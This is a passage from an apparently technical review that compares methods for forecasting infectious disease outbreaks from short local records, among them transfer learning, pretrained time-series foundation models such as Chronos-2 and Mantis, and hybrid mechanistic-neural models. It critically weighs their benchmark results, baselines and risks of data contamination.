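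The study does not compare its forecasts with a persistence baseline or with a model trained only on the new disease's early counts, the two comparisons a health agency would need most. It therefore shows that training on a related disease can produce useful forecasts before local data exist, but not that it improves on training with the scarce local data an agency does have.

In March 2020, COVID-19 also disrupted the data on doctor visits for flu-like illness. Visits rose when they normally fall, partly because people with COVID-19 had similar symptoms. Rodríguez, Muralidhar and colleagues (2020), in *Steering a Historical Disease Forecasting Model Under a Pandemic*, built CALI-Net to adapt a flu model trained on visits since 2004. They added a second network that used 15 new signals, including COVID-19 cases, tests, thermometer readings and tweets. Because these signals covered only a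 few months, they trained a single version of this network for all ten US regions and the nation.

The system had to keep what was still useful in the old model without copying its mistakes. During training, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore penalised the new network for departing from the old model's predictions, but less so in weeks when the old model had been wrong. The weight for each week was

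weight = 1 − (old model's squared error) ÷ (range of its squared errors)

If the squared errors ranged from 0 to 4, a week with a squared error of 1 would get a weight of 0.75, and the worst week would get a weight of 0.

CALI-Net beat the old model in all 11 areas during the unusual rise and in six during the decline that followed. Over the full seven weeks, it was the best method in five areas, the same number as a leading flu model that used no COVID-19 data. The test was small, with 77 one-week forecasts from one spring, and it used data collected in May 2020, after the weeks being forecast. The weighting also seemed to make longer-range forecasts worse.

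### Who decides what is similar?

A sceptic can object that researchers choose which places or diseases count as similar, often after they have seen how the outbreaks developed. Roster and colleagues paired dengue with Zika when records of both were already available. They reply that epidemiologists could have made the same choice early on from the way the diseases spread. That is plausible, since the same mosquitoes carry both viruses. But when researchers can freely choose which place or disease to train on, a chance result can look like a real improvement, just as it can when they pick the best-scoring of ten equally good models.

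A rule fixed in advance prevents this kind of selection, but it can be a poor rule, as the match between Kalmar and Västmanland shows. Roster and colleagues suggest choosing the source by its correlation with the target series. In their simulated epidemics, borrowing worked well for the disease most correlated with the source and badly for one with a correlation near zero. However, a forecaster has to choose early in an outbreak, when any two growing outbreaks are strongly correlated.

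Other measures of similarity can reverse the ranking. If the death rate was the same in all the simulations, their equations imply an R₀ of 2.4 for the source disease. The target they treat as most similar has an R₀ of 6.3, and the one they treat as least similar has an R₀ of 2.0.

A forecaster can also use an algorithm to weight each source example, but this requires enough local data to assess how useful each example is. In Goa and Maharashtra, Keshavamurthy and Charles used local cases to reweight the examples for their boosted trees. Reweighting gave a higher MAE at all three horizons than training the trees only on the other areas.

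A forecaster with many sources may not need to pick one that matches the target. *Flusion* trained on every available state and included location as an input. Its trees made little use of location except for Puerto Rico, where flu follows a different pattern. The three data sources still had to be chosen, but all three measured flu in the same country. Beesley and colleagues went further by comparing fixed groups of source data, from a single data stream to all 66 diseases, instead of hand-picked pairs.

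## The case for large pretrained forecasting models

Training one model on many related series takes a team that can collect, clean and match the source data. A health department without such a team can download a pretrained time-series foundation model, enter its 104 weekly counts, and get a forecast within seconds. The department uses its small data set only as input and does not fit a model to it. Lau and colleagues expect this approach to be especially valuable where resources are limited.

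### How a model forecasts a series it has never seen

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a foundation model from Amazon with 120 million parameters, which stay fixed when a new series arrives. The model first rescales the series using its own past values, for example by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. It then cuts the series into short, non-overlapping stretches called patches. With eight-week patches, 104 weekly counts would make 13. A small neural network turns each patch, together with markers for its position in time and any missing weeks, into a list of numbers.

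The main part of the model is a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models. For each patch, its attention mechanism calculates weights for the other patches and mixes in information from those with the highest weights. If recent weeks resemble the start of last winter's rise, the weeks that followed that rise can strongly influence the forecast. The model outputs quantiles for all future weeks at once, from the 1st percentile to the 99th.

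The model learns to do this during pretraining. Its developers give it the beginning of a series, have it predict quantiles of the rest, and adjust its parameters to reduce the same kind of penalty that *Flusion* uses. After training on a very large number of series, the model has a general rule for turning a recent history into a range of likely futures.

The original Chronos sorts the rescaled values into bins and treats each bin as a token. It then predicts one token at a time, as a language model does with text, so an early error affects every later prediction. Google's TimesFM also forecasts in sequence, but it uses patches.

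A model making a zero-shot forecast does not fit its parameters to the local record, so chance patterns there cannot distort them. But if the local disease behaves unlike anything in the pretraining data, the forecast will be biased, and a longer local record may not correct the bias. When the local record covers only two winters, the model must also base its range for the next winter mostly on other series.

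A health department can give Chronos-2 additional data, such as admissions in neighbouring states or its own record of doctor visits, without training anything. Chronos-2 has a second kind of attention, called group attention, which compares several series at the same point in time. It can therefore use this week's rise in Michigan when it forecasts Ohio, whereas *Flusion* uses other states only as training examples. Ansari and colleagues found that group attention improved accuracy on average, with a particularly large gain on a benchmark of short series.

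Fine-tuning can improve the forecasts further, but it needs data. In a test on 1,582 German river catchments, Chronos-2 predicted river flow with a median score of 0.68 without fine-tuning, where 1 is perfect. A specialist model scored 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched it after fine-tuning on the catchment data. A department with one short series cannot rely on a similar gain, because fine-tuning brings back the risk of overfitting.

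### Pretraining on series from every field

Most foundation models learn mainly from data unrelated to disease. Chronos-2 trained on real series from many fields and on artificial ones. Its developers made the artificial series by generating random curves with trends, seasons and irregular noise, then combining them so that some series followed others after a delay. Hospital admissions also follow infections after a delay, so the model can learn to detect such patterns without training on any health data. TimesFM also trained on both real and artificial series. On 100 forecasting tasks from many fields, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average than either TimesFM or TiRex, the model that Shukla and colleagues combine with a small dengue correction.

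Some evidence suggests that this general training carries over to epidemics. Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues, in *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, tested five foundation models on diseases including flu, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), chickenpox and dengue, and found strong short-term accuracy. Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with the ensemble of RespiCast, the European counterpart of FluSight. The comparison covered respiratory infections and flu-like illness in 31 countries over 67 rolling test windows between October 2024 and January 2026. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as the ensemble one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons. Giving it data from all the countries together improved its forecasts further.

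This is an impressive result for a model with no built-in information about infection, since the ensemble combines mechanistic and statistical models from many teams. But Amazon's researchers tested their own model and first reported on it in October 2025, so for most of the test period they were forecasting weeks that had already passed, while the RespiCast teams forecast them in real time.

### Pretraining on past epidemics

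Disease records are closer to the task, but there are far fewer of them. Even the 66-disease collection of Beesley and colleagues is tiny compared with the data needed to pretrain a general model.

*Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) builds some theory into its model, CAPE, to try to get more out of such records. People recover from some diseases with lasting immunity but can catch others again straight away, so CAPE learns a set of prototypes that represent different compartmental patterns and combines them to suit each new series. It had lower zero-shot errors than the models it was compared with, including general foundation models. This supports the use of disease records, although the model's own developers again ran the test.

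### Pretraining on simulated outbreaks

Simulated outbreaks can provide training data when real records are scarce. In *Mantis*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 400 million days of simulated outbreaks and no real data. Their simulator draws a disease at random, with its own infectious period, immunity, seasonality and number of waves. The disease may spread from person to person, through insects or through the environment. A second step makes the results look like surveillance data by removing some cases, delaying others and adding noise. The finished model takes up to 112 weeks of a real series as input and needs no fitting.

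Dudley and colleagues compared Mantis with models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub on state-level deaths early in the pandemic. They tried to give it only the data available on each forecast date. The table gives each model's errors relative to the persistence baseline:

| Model | Relative MAE | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.65 | 0.63 | 91% |
| Hub ensemble | 0.66 | 0.61 | 90% |
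| UMass-MechBayes | 0.67 | 0.63 | 93% |
| SARIMA (seasonal statistical model) | 1.08 | 1.10 | 81% |

Mantis did about as well as an ensemble of dozens of models. But so did UMass-MechBayes, a Bayesian compartmental model, which suggests that a small model with good priors can contain much of the same useful knowledge.

Mantis also had an advantage that the hub's teams lacked in 2020, because its developers knew what sort of epidemic to simulate. Dudley and colleagues built their simulator after the pandemic and designed it to cover "COVID-like pandemic dynamics", although they did not train the model on the real death counts.

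The other tests are less open to this objection. Mantis had a relative MAE of 0.85 for local flu admissions, 0.75 for dengue, 0.83 for smallpox and 0.80 for scarlet fever, lower than the three other methods each time. The other methods, two statistical models and a neural network, were refitted at every forecast date, and none beat the persistence baseline on local flu admissions. Mantis's weakness was timing. In the Brazilian state of Alagoas, it predicted the height of the 2004 dengue surge well but placed it 18 weeks too early.

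To measure what the simulations contributed to Mantis, Dudley and colleagues trained the same network only on real COVID-19 data, updating it as the pandemic went on. Its error was 262 percent higher than that of Mantis. A much smaller network trained on the simulations had an error 89 percent higher. A large network therefore needs the simulated data, and a very small one can't make full use of it. These comparisons don't show that simulation is better than general pretraining. Dudley and colleagues also tried Chronos and another general model, but found them uncompetitive and left them out of the published results.

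In *Reservoir*, Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026) publicly released the simulator along with 500,000 simulated outbreaks covering a billion days. They report that Mantis has done well on 16 diseases and that public health agencies in several countries use it.

The simulations still leave out important parts of real epidemics. People in them do not become more careful as the risk rises, an omission that can also make simple compartmental models fail, and hospitals never run out of beds. By default, the simulator also discards runs that end with fewer than ten infections, or fewer than five for diseases already circulating. Real introductions of a disease often die out after that few infections, so a model trained on the remaining runs may predict outbreaks too often in places that usually see only isolated cases.

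### EpiCastBench: 15 models on 40 data sets

In EpiCastBench, the broadest comparison of general foundation models on disease data, Panja and colleagues tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM, both zero-shot, against 13 other models on 40 data sets of 60 to 2,088 time points. The other models included a naive forecast, random forests, boosted trees and several kinds of neural network, which they trained separately on each data set. They forecast the end of each record at three horizons: 7, 14 and 30 days for daily data, 4, 8 and 12 weeks for weekly data, and 6, 12 and 24 months for monthly data.

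The main score was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the MAE for each place by the average change between consecutive observations in that place's training data. Lower scores are better, and every place counts equally, whatever its size.

The two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, took the top two places overall. At the shortest horizon, Chronos-2 had an average rank of 2.04 among the 15 models, and TimesFM had 2.43. The next best was KAN, a neural network with adjustable curves in place of simple weights, at 5.66. One of the two foundation models had or tied for the lowest mean absolute scaled error (MASE) on 33 of the 40 data sets. Chronos-2 also ranked first at the middle horizon, and TimesFM ranked first at the longest.

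Seven of the data sets have fewer than 100 time points. These are the results at the shortest horizon:

| Data set | Length | Zeros | Best MASE, foundation models | Best MASE, other models | Lowest MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Chile | 97 days | 71% | 1.31 | 1.13 | DeepAR |
| COVID-19, Spain | 65 days | 7% | 0.21 | 0.28 | Chronos-2 |
| Chikungunya, Brazil | 72 months | 45% | 0.29 | 0.61 | TSMixer |
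| Dengue, Argentina | 92 weeks | 20% | 0.18 | 0.91 | KAN |
| Dengue, Taiwan | 97 weeks | 23% | 0.15 | 5.61 | TimesFM |
| Zika, Colombia | 97 weeks | 3% | 0.17 | 1.21 | Chronos-2 |
| Tuberculosis, China | 60 months | 0% | 0.78 | 1.28 | Chronos-2 |

A foundation model had the lowest MASE on six of the seven but the lowest MAE on only four. MAE depends mostly on places with many cases, so the foundation models probably did better in the typical Brazilian state or Argentine province than in the ones with the largest outbreaks.

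Panja and colleagues conclude that the foundation models lead less consistently on small data sets with many zeros. That conclusion rests on very few cases, mainly Chile and, by some measures, chikungunya in Brazil. On the Mexican Zika data, which are mostly zeros, Chronos-2 beat all the conventional models. Results for short series also varied with the forecast horizon. Simpler models did better on Spain's COVID-19 data at the middle horizon and on Chinese tuberculosis data at the longest.

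### Weak rivals and a doubtful baseline

The gaps in these results are large partly because some of the other models had learned poorly. Panja and colleagues left nearly all settings at their defaults and acknowledge that tuning could improve the results. Each training example used 24 values to predict the next 12. With the last six months held back, the Chinese tuberculosis data provide only 19 heavily overlapping examples per province.

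DeepAR, a neural network that often does well when tuned, had a symmetric percentage error of 199.9 percent on the provincial tuberculosis data, out of a maximum of 200. It must have predicted almost no cases in provinces that averaged about 2,000 a month. LSTM, TSMixer and the plain transformer failed in the same way. A competent analyst would have noticed and fixed the problem, so beating these four models is weak evidence for the value of pretraining.

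Their failure may also explain why the foundation models did worse on Brazilian chikungunya and on COVID-19 in Chile, where the same four networks had the lowest MAEs. If the networks predicted almost no cases there too, they would have scored well because most places had few or no cases, but their forecasts would be useless as warnings.

A bigger problem is that the naive forecast may not be the persistence baseline Panja and colleagues describe, which repeats the last observed value. On the Czech COVID-19 data, it missed by an average of 217 cases a day in each region, while Chronos-2 and several simple models missed by about one. Cases had almost disappeared by the test period in May 2024, so repeating the last value should have worked well. The published errors look more like what repeating the historical average would produce. If so, the benchmark does not show whether foundation models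 beat persistence, which is the comparison that matters most to a health department.

At least one data set also seems to contain the wrong kind of data. The worst models' errors for India exceed a million cases per state, which suggests that its series are running totals instead of new cases.

Finally, the benchmark scores only single-number forecasts, so it does not test the ranges that Chronos-2 produces.

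### Could the models have seen the answers?

EpiCastBench consists of public data, including national COVID-19 counts, CDC flu records and a well-known archive of historical US disease reports. Developers of foundation models also collect public data. If the pretraining data included a test series, the model may have trained on the values it was supposed to predict, a problem researchers call contamination. Panja and colleagues do not mention contamination in their list of limitations.

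Contamination would not require exact copies of the test data. COVID-19 counts from Germany in a model's training data, for example, would indicate roughly when the Omicron wave arrived in Belgium. The conventional models trained only on the earlier part of each test series, so they did not have this information.

The results show no obvious sign of memorisation. The Hungarian chickenpox benchmark has been public since 2021, yet TiDE, a conventional network, beat both foundation models on it at the shortest horizon, with a MASE of 0.91 against 1.12 for Chronos-2. This result does not rule out contamination on other data sets. The only reliable test is to forecast weeks after the model's release, as in the last few months of the RespiCast comparison. Mantis avoids this form of the problem because it was trained on no real series, though the designers of a simulator can still build in hindsight.

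### Seventeen models on US regional flu

The University of Virginia study by Jafari and colleagues allows a closer look at what pretraining adds, because it trains the same network with and without it. Jafari and colleagues compared 17 models on doctor visits for flu-like illness in ten US regions, one to four weeks ahead. They used about twenty years of data and scored forecasts by average squared error. The table shows the results for two transformers, PatchTST and iTransformer, averaged over the four horizons:

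| Pretraining data | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.439 | 0.471 |
| Flu hospital admissions | 0.412 | 0.422 |
| M4 (about 100,000 series from many fields) | 0.415 | 0.443 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.419 | 0.490 |
| Road traffic | 0.422 | 0.465 |

After pretraining, Jafari and colleagues trained each model further on doctor visits, so none of these forecasts is zero-shot. Flu admissions were the best pretraining data for both models, though they cover only about three seasons in ten regions, or roughly 1,600 weekly values. A small amount of closely related data was therefore at least as useful as a huge general collection. Pretraining on disease data did not always help, since pretraining on COVID-19 deaths made iTransformer worse.

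The benefit of the admissions data may be overstated. These data cover the most recent seasons, and the test period for doctor visits appears to cover roughly the last four years. Unless Jafari and colleagues left the overlapping weeks out of pretraining, the model was pretrained on admissions data from some of the winters used to test it.

The gains were also modest. Pretraining on admissions lowered PatchTST's error by 6 percent. Retraining the model on new data every ten weeks, without pretraining, lowered it by 4 percent.

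Pretraining reduced absolute error most at three and four weeks, as Jafari and colleagues emphasise, but absolute errors grow with the horizon anyway. In percentage terms, the longer horizons benefited more for PatchTST but not for iTransformer. Pretraining on admissions reduced PatchTST's error by 4 percent at one week and 6 percent at four, and iTransformer's by 15 and 10 percent. In a separate test on the last six months of data, it did not reduce PatchTST's error at one week but reduced it by 15 percent at four.

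### Held-out regions and short histories

Jafari and colleagues tested whether models can forecast regions they have not trained on by training them on some regions and testing them on the rest. PatchTST's error one week ahead was 0.166, compared with 0.127 when it had trained on the test regions' own past. The error of an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, was 0.197, compared with 0.122.

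They attribute the increase to the difficulty of moving to new regions, but the results for Chronos suggest another cause. One version of Chronos, which had not trained on any of the regions, went from 0.151 to 0.218, a larger percentage increase than PatchTST's. The held-out test must therefore have been harder in itself, and PatchTST may have lost little by moving to a new region. With only ten regions, it's hard to estimate that loss more precisely.

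The length of the local record mattered most at longer horizons. In the six-month test, the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) network's error at four weeks ahead was 1.04 when it was trained on three years of doctor visits and 0.75 when it was trained on twenty. At one week ahead, the version trained on three years was slightly better. Both results are unsurprising, since three years of data include so few winters.

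The results for hospital admissions are the most relevant to the health department in the example, because that series is nearly as short as its own. Here a deliberately tiny LSTM beat every larger single model:

| Model | Admissions only | With doctor visits added |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny LSTM | 2.62 | 2.37 |
| TFT | 3.20 | 2.95 |
| LSTM | 3.29 | 2.69 |
| iTransformer | 3.45 | 3.44 |
| PatchTST | 3.61 | 3.43 |
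| TimeLLM | 5.95 | 4.33 |

*Average squared error on rescaled admissions, in thousandths.*

The tiny LSTM did better without the doctor-visit data than any of the larger models did with them. This supports the case for small models, but it does not show that they beat zero-shot forecasting, because the study did not run Chronos on admissions and did not include Chronos-2 or TimesFM.

MultiFoundationCore, which Jafari and colleagues developed, performed best overall on both doctor visits and admissions. It learns how to combine the forecasts of several pretrained models. Its error was 7 percent below that of the best single model for doctor visits and 5 percent below that of the tiny LSTM for admissions. Leads of this size are not strong evidence, because researchers usually know best how to set up their own model. The study also does not compare it with a plain average of the same forecasts,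 which would show whether learning how to combine them helped. MultiFoundationCore was left out of the held-out-region test because its design does not allow for one.

### Do language models have a place?

Models that borrow from language processing did poorly in the Virginia study. TimeLLM, which converts numbers into a form that the language model GPT-2 can process, had an average error of 0.724 on doctor visits even after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, its one-week forecasts were far worse than predicting the historical average. The best version of Chronos had an error of 0.683. Jafari and colleagues argue that turning counts into word-like tokens loses information about their size and slope.

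The comparison put Chronos at a disadvantage because it ran zero-shot against networks trained on many years of data from the same regions. A health department with a short record could not have trained those networks as well. Chronos also beat the one conventional statistical model in the study, with an error of 1.25 against 1.98 for forecasts four weeks ahead. Its successor, Chronos-2, uses patches instead of tokens, so the objection to tokens does not apply to it.

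The best argument for language models is that they can use written information as well as case counts. In late 2021, a forecast based only on case counts could not anticipate the arrival of Omicron, but laboratories were already publishing reports about it. Similarly, a government may announce on Friday that schools will close on Monday, and the counts will not reflect the closure for a week or more. Such information matters most when the local record is short, because a short record is unlikely to include an earlier variant or school closure for the model to learn from.

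Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities built PandemicLLM on this idea. HospiMedica's *New AI Tool Accurately Predicts Spread of Infectious Disease* (2025) reports that the model significantly outperformed existing methods and that its developers designed it for periods when variants emerge or policies shift. Lauren Gardner, one of the developers, explains in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence reimagines infectious disease forecasting* that COVID-19 was hard to predict because complex factors "were constantly changing".

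That is a weakness of models that use only numerical data, and tests on seasonal flu, such as the Virginia study, barely test for it. But contamination is a greater concern for language models than for numerical ones, because language models learn from vast amounts of text, including many accounts of how each COVID-19 wave turned out. A test on past waves cannot easily separate reasoning about a variant report from recall of what happened next, so only forecasts made before the outcome can settle the matter.

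A language model can contribute to a forecast while other models produce the numbers. In *EpiGuard* (2026), a language model assesses the evidence about an outbreak, and a pool of numerical models, including several time-series foundation models, makes the forecasts. The system chooses among them for each task because no single foundation model was consistently the best across surveillance settings. In one case study, it used 12 weeks of counts to forecast the next four weeks of an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection. It predicted the rise before the official notice, while forecasts from the comparison methods mostly stayed near the earlier level. This one case does not establish how often the system would predict outbreaks that do not occur.

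## The case for joining a large model to a mechanistic model and a small local correction

A health department that runs a pretrained model zero-shot for a year will collect about 50 forecasts and their outcomes. If the forecasts were 25 percent too high all year, the department can multiply the next one by 0.8. This correction requires learning only one number from local data and leaves the model's millions of parameters unchanged. Some hybrids add a mechanistic model so that the correction can respond to something the large model does not use, such as rainfall.

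The regression formula given earlier shows the advantage of fitting only a few coefficients. Each one adds σ²/*n* to the expected error, so with 50 independent weeks, two coefficients add 4 percent to the noise and 25 add 50 percent. But a small correction can only fix simple errors that stay the same over time.

### From millions of local parameters to two

Full fine-tuning continues the training of every parameter on the target series. TiRex, one of the smaller foundation models, has 35 million parameters (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026, *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*). Because the parameters start from their pretrained values, 104 weekly counts do not have to determine them from scratch, but the model can still overfit or lose useful knowledge from pretraining, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat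 and colleagues, 2026) recommends full fine-tuning only when the target differs greatly from the pretraining data and there is enough target data.

Adapters are small trainable parts that a forecaster adds to a frozen model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common version, the forecaster leaves a layer's weight matrix *W* unchanged and replaces it in the calculation with

*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* has 512 rows and 512 columns, it contains 262,144 numbers. If *B* has four columns and *A* has four rows, they contain 4,096 numbers between them, or 1.6 percent as many. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that having fewer trainable numbers helps protect against overfitting on small data sets. Even so, 4,096 is a lot for a two-year record, and a foundation model has many layers. One of the most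 economical methods in the survey by Xie and colleagues adapts the smallest version of Chronos with 2,400 parameters, which is still 23 for each week of a 104-week record.

A forecaster can also leave the network untouched and correct only its output:

| Method | What local data change | Example of numbers learned locally |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every parameter | 35 million in TiRex |
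| LoRA | Small additions to chosen layers | 4,096 for one layer |
| Correction for each region | A scale and an offset per region | 44 for 22 Mexican states |
| Shared correction | One scale and one offset | 2 |

Evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Laglil and colleagues found that it consistently improved on zero-shot forecasts across data sets from several fields. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) compared zero-shot forecasts, LoRA and full fine-tuning on business process data, and notes that full fine-tuning is more likely to overfit when data are limited. Xie and colleagues reviewed experiments in that field and report that the gains from fine-tuning were sometimes small and could disappear on smaller or more complex data sets. They also describe a form of fine-tuning that improved single-number forecasts but could make the forecast ranges worse. A hospital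 that plans for the worst case would therefore need to check the ranges as well as the single-number forecasts.

### A dengue forecast with two local parameters

TREA-Net, which Shukla and colleagues presented in July 2026, is the clearest example of a small local correction. It starts from a base forecast from any model, and it got its best results when TiRex, used zero-shot, supplied that forecast.

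A second forecast comes from a dengue model driven by climate, called ETSIR. Let *y* be the logarithm of one plus the week's cases. The model predicts

next *y* = [*c*₀ + *c*₁ × (sum of recent values of *y*) + rainfall effect + temperature effect] × latest *y*

The rainfall and temperature effects are straight lines that change slope at a threshold. This suits dengue because moderate rain creates pools where mosquitoes breed, while heavy rain can wash the larvae away. Transmission also rises with temperature up to about 29°C and then falls.

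The equation is fragile when the record is short, because the model reapplies the bracket for each week ahead. Suppose a region has 50 cases a week and the bracket should equal 1, so that cases stay level. If the forecaster estimates the bracket as 1.05, the forecast for week eight is about 330 cases, and if the estimate is 1.10, it is about 4,600. Shukla and colleagues therefore use the dengue model only as an input to the correction.

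The correction takes three rescaled numbers for each region and week: the base forecast, the dengue model's forecast and the absolute difference between them. One small neural network turns them into a residual, a proposed change to the base forecast. Another produces a gate between 0 and 1, which sets how much of that change to apply. The two networks have about 5,000 parameters in total.

Shukla and colleagues trained both networks on Colombia and Nicaragua, then froze them. Colombia supplied about 2.4 times as many training examples, so they gave each Colombian example less weight to make the two countries count equally. The same networks process each region separately, so the correction works in a country with any number of regions.

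For a new country, the forecast on the rescaled axis is

forecast = base + γ × gate × residual + β

The local data determine only γ, which scales the borrowed correction, and β, which shifts every forecast by the same amount. (These are not the recovery and transmission rates that γ and β denote in compartmental models.) Suppose that 0 to 200 cases are rescaled to 0 to 1. The base forecast is 100 cases, or 0.5, the gate is 0.5 and the residual is −0.2. With γ = 0.8 and β = 0.01, the result is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.01 = 0.43, or 86 cases.

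Fitting γ and β is much like drawing a straight line through a plot of the base model's past errors against the proposed corrections, with γ as the slope and β as the intercept. If the borrowed correction has no relation to the local errors, γ should be near zero, and the forecast will stay close to the base forecast.

Shukla and colleagues also use the target country's short record to estimate the dengue model's eight coefficients and thresholds. The model needs future weather as an input, for which they use the average for each calendar week of the training period. With 78 weeks of data, each average covers only one or two years.

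### Results in Mexico and Malaysia

Shukla and colleagues also tried the correction on PatchTST, which they trained only on the short local record. The table shows the MAE in weekly cases for forecasts up to eight weeks ahead:

| Model | Malaysia, 78 weeks | Malaysia, 104 weeks | Mexico, 78 weeks | Mexico, 104 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue model alone | 1,334.9 | 557.2 | 72.0 | 66.7 |
| PatchTST | 49.3 | 50.5 | 89.5 | 87.7 |
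| PatchTST with correction | 47.8 | 49.7 | 74.4 | 87.7 |
| TiRex, zero-shot | 23.8 | 26.6 | 54.9 | 60.1 |
| TiRex with correction | 22.6 | 25.5 | 52.4 | 51.2 |

The correction lowered TiRex's error by 7.1 percent on average. About half of that comes from one result, a 14.8 percent reduction in Mexico with 104 weeks of data. The other three reductions were between 4 and 5 percent.

The 78-week and 104-week columns cover different test periods, because the test includes every week after the shortened record. In Mexico, the test has 130 weeks with the 78-week record and 104 weeks with the 104-week record. TiRex did not train on either record, yet its error was higher in both 104-week columns, so those test weeks must have been harder to forecast. The larger gain in Mexico with 104 weeks may also be due to the test weeks, so it does not show that six more months of data improved the correction.

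Shukla and colleagues report statistically significant improvements in nine of ten combinations of base model and country. Each test used ten comparisons, from five random seeds at each of the two record lengths. Changing the seed alters the training but not the outbreaks, so the tests show that the gains do not depend on a lucky training run. They provide little evidence about whether the gains would recur in other years or countries. Shukla and colleagues also do not report the error of a persistence baseline.

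### Which parts of the correction mattered

Shukla and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time, using TiRex and 104 weeks of data:

| Version | MAE, Malaysia | MAE, Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Full TREA-Net | 25.5 | 51.2 |
| Without the dengue model | 27.4 | 57.1 |
| Correction trained only on the target country | 26.8 | 51.0 |
| Separate γ and β for each region | 25.5 | 50.8 |

Without the dengue model, the error was 9.5 percent higher on average, and in Malaysia it was even higher than the error of TiRex alone. A forecast that is useless by itself can therefore still improve another. One reason may be that the gate learned when to give the dengue model little weight. In Malaysian states where the dengue model did worse relative to persistence, the gate value tended to be lower, with a correlation of −0.70. There was no such pattern across Mexican states.

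The evidence for borrowing from Colombia and Nicaragua is weaker. In Malaysia, training the correction on local data alone raised the error by 5 percent. In Mexico, where TiRex had its largest gain, it made no difference, so that gain did not require any source data. This is possibly because Mexico's 104 weeks provide more training examples than their number suggests. The correction treats every region and forecast week separately, which turns 51 overlapping windows from 22 states into almost 9,000 examples.

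Giving each region its own parameters brought no real gain, although it raised the number of local parameters from two to 30 in Malaysia and 44 in Mexico. This supports the simpler correction. However, the study has no version with γ fixed at 1 and β at 0, which would apply the borrowed correction without local adjustment, so it cannot show how much the two local parameters contribute.

The forecast intervals were too narrow. Those meant to contain 90 percent of outcomes contained about 87 percent in Mexico and 81 percent in Malaysia. Shukla and colleagues link this to the test weeks having larger epidemics than the mostly quiet validation weeks. TiRex alone had about the same coverage, so the correction did not cause the problem. In Mexico, the correction made the intervals for week eight 29.6 percent narrower without lowering their coverage.

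### Learning compartmental parameters from past outbreaks

TREA-Net uses the mechanistic model in a supporting role. In other hybrids, a neural network estimates the parameters of compartmental equations, which then produce the forecast. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* took this approach in 2020, letting the rates of movement between compartments depend on local conditions. A recent successor, *Prior Knowledge-enhanced Spatio-temporal Epidemic Forecasting*, uses expert knowledge of plausible parameter values to keep the estimates stable in regions with little data.

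A history-guided model applied the idea to the first weeks of a pandemic. It uses a neural network trained on earlier outbreaks, including SARS in 2003, Ebola in 2014, dengue and seasonal flu. The network takes the first two to eight weeks of cases in a new outbreak, along with facts such as how the disease spreads and how much the country spends on health care, and sets the 12 parameters of a compartmental model. The compartmental model's equations then give the cumulative case curve up to week 12.

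The developers tested the history-guided version on early COVID-19 in 227 locations, comparing it with the same compartmental model fitted separately to each location. Its median error was 59 percent lower with two weeks of data, 50 percent lower with four weeks and 22 percent lower with six. With eight weeks there was no significant difference. One would expect this pattern if past outbreaks mainly make up for missing local data. When the developers removed the past outbreaks and the background facts, errors rose, especially with the shortest records.

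The equations also mattered. With four weeks of data, the history-guided model's median error was 84 percent lower than that of a recurrent neural network trained on the same past outbreaks but without a compartmental model.

This was a retrospective test, and the compartmental model already allowed for government action and a later resurgence of cases. Forecasters in early 2020 might not have included either. In a test on the 2022 mpox outbreak that used only earlier outbreaks as history, the history-guided model had the lowest average error with two, four and six weeks of data. The developers trained the network on the early weeks of all locations together, so the local data also did more than set 12 numbers for one place.

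### Networks constrained by epidemic equations

Equations can also guide a neural network during training without producing the forecast themselves. In *EINNs* (2023), Rodríguez, Cui and colleagues trained a network to produce a curve for each compartment. They penalised it both for the gap between predicted and recorded deaths and for the gap between each curve's slope and the slope that the equations require. If 700 people are infected and a tenth of them recover each day, the recovered group should grow by 70 a day. A curve that grows by 50 a day is off by 20, which adds 400 to the squared penalty.

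This first network takes only the date as input. A second, recurrent network learned to reproduce the first network's curves from data such as mobility, surveys and hospital records, and made the forecasts. For COVID-19 deaths one to four weeks ahead, its normalised error was 0.54, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary recurrent network and 2.35 for the compartmental model. Its forecasts also followed the epidemic's trend far better than the ordinary network's. For flu five to eight weeks ahead, a simple combination of the two kinds of model had a lower error than the second network, but the combination's forecasts tended to move in the opposite direction to the epidemic.

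The tests covered the nation and 47 states. Rodríguez and colleagues left out Alaska, Montana and Wyoming because deaths there were too sparse to fit the compartmental model well, so the results do not show how the method performs in the places where small data sets cause the most trouble.

Later tests were less favourable. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (Su, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed on simulated data that an equation penalty works when recovered people stay immune. When immunity wears off and the forecaster sees only infections, many combinations of hidden compartments fit the data equally well, and long-range forecasts are inaccurate. On real visits for flu-like illness, a version of EINNs had an error of 0.0302, against 0.0216 for ARIMA, a standard statistical model. The comparison was somewhat unfair to EINNs because Su and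 colleagues gave every model only the illness series, without the additional signals EINNs was designed to use.

Their own hybrid, EpiNode, had an error of 0.0093. It splits the series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, then uses these to set the rates of transmission, recovery and loss of immunity within allowed ranges. The split helps because three rates that can change every week amount to 312 unknown values over 104 weeks, far too many to estimate freely. EpiNode trained on part of a three-year record and forecast the rest, which is much further ahead than FluSight's one to four weeks. It also gives no forecast ranges.

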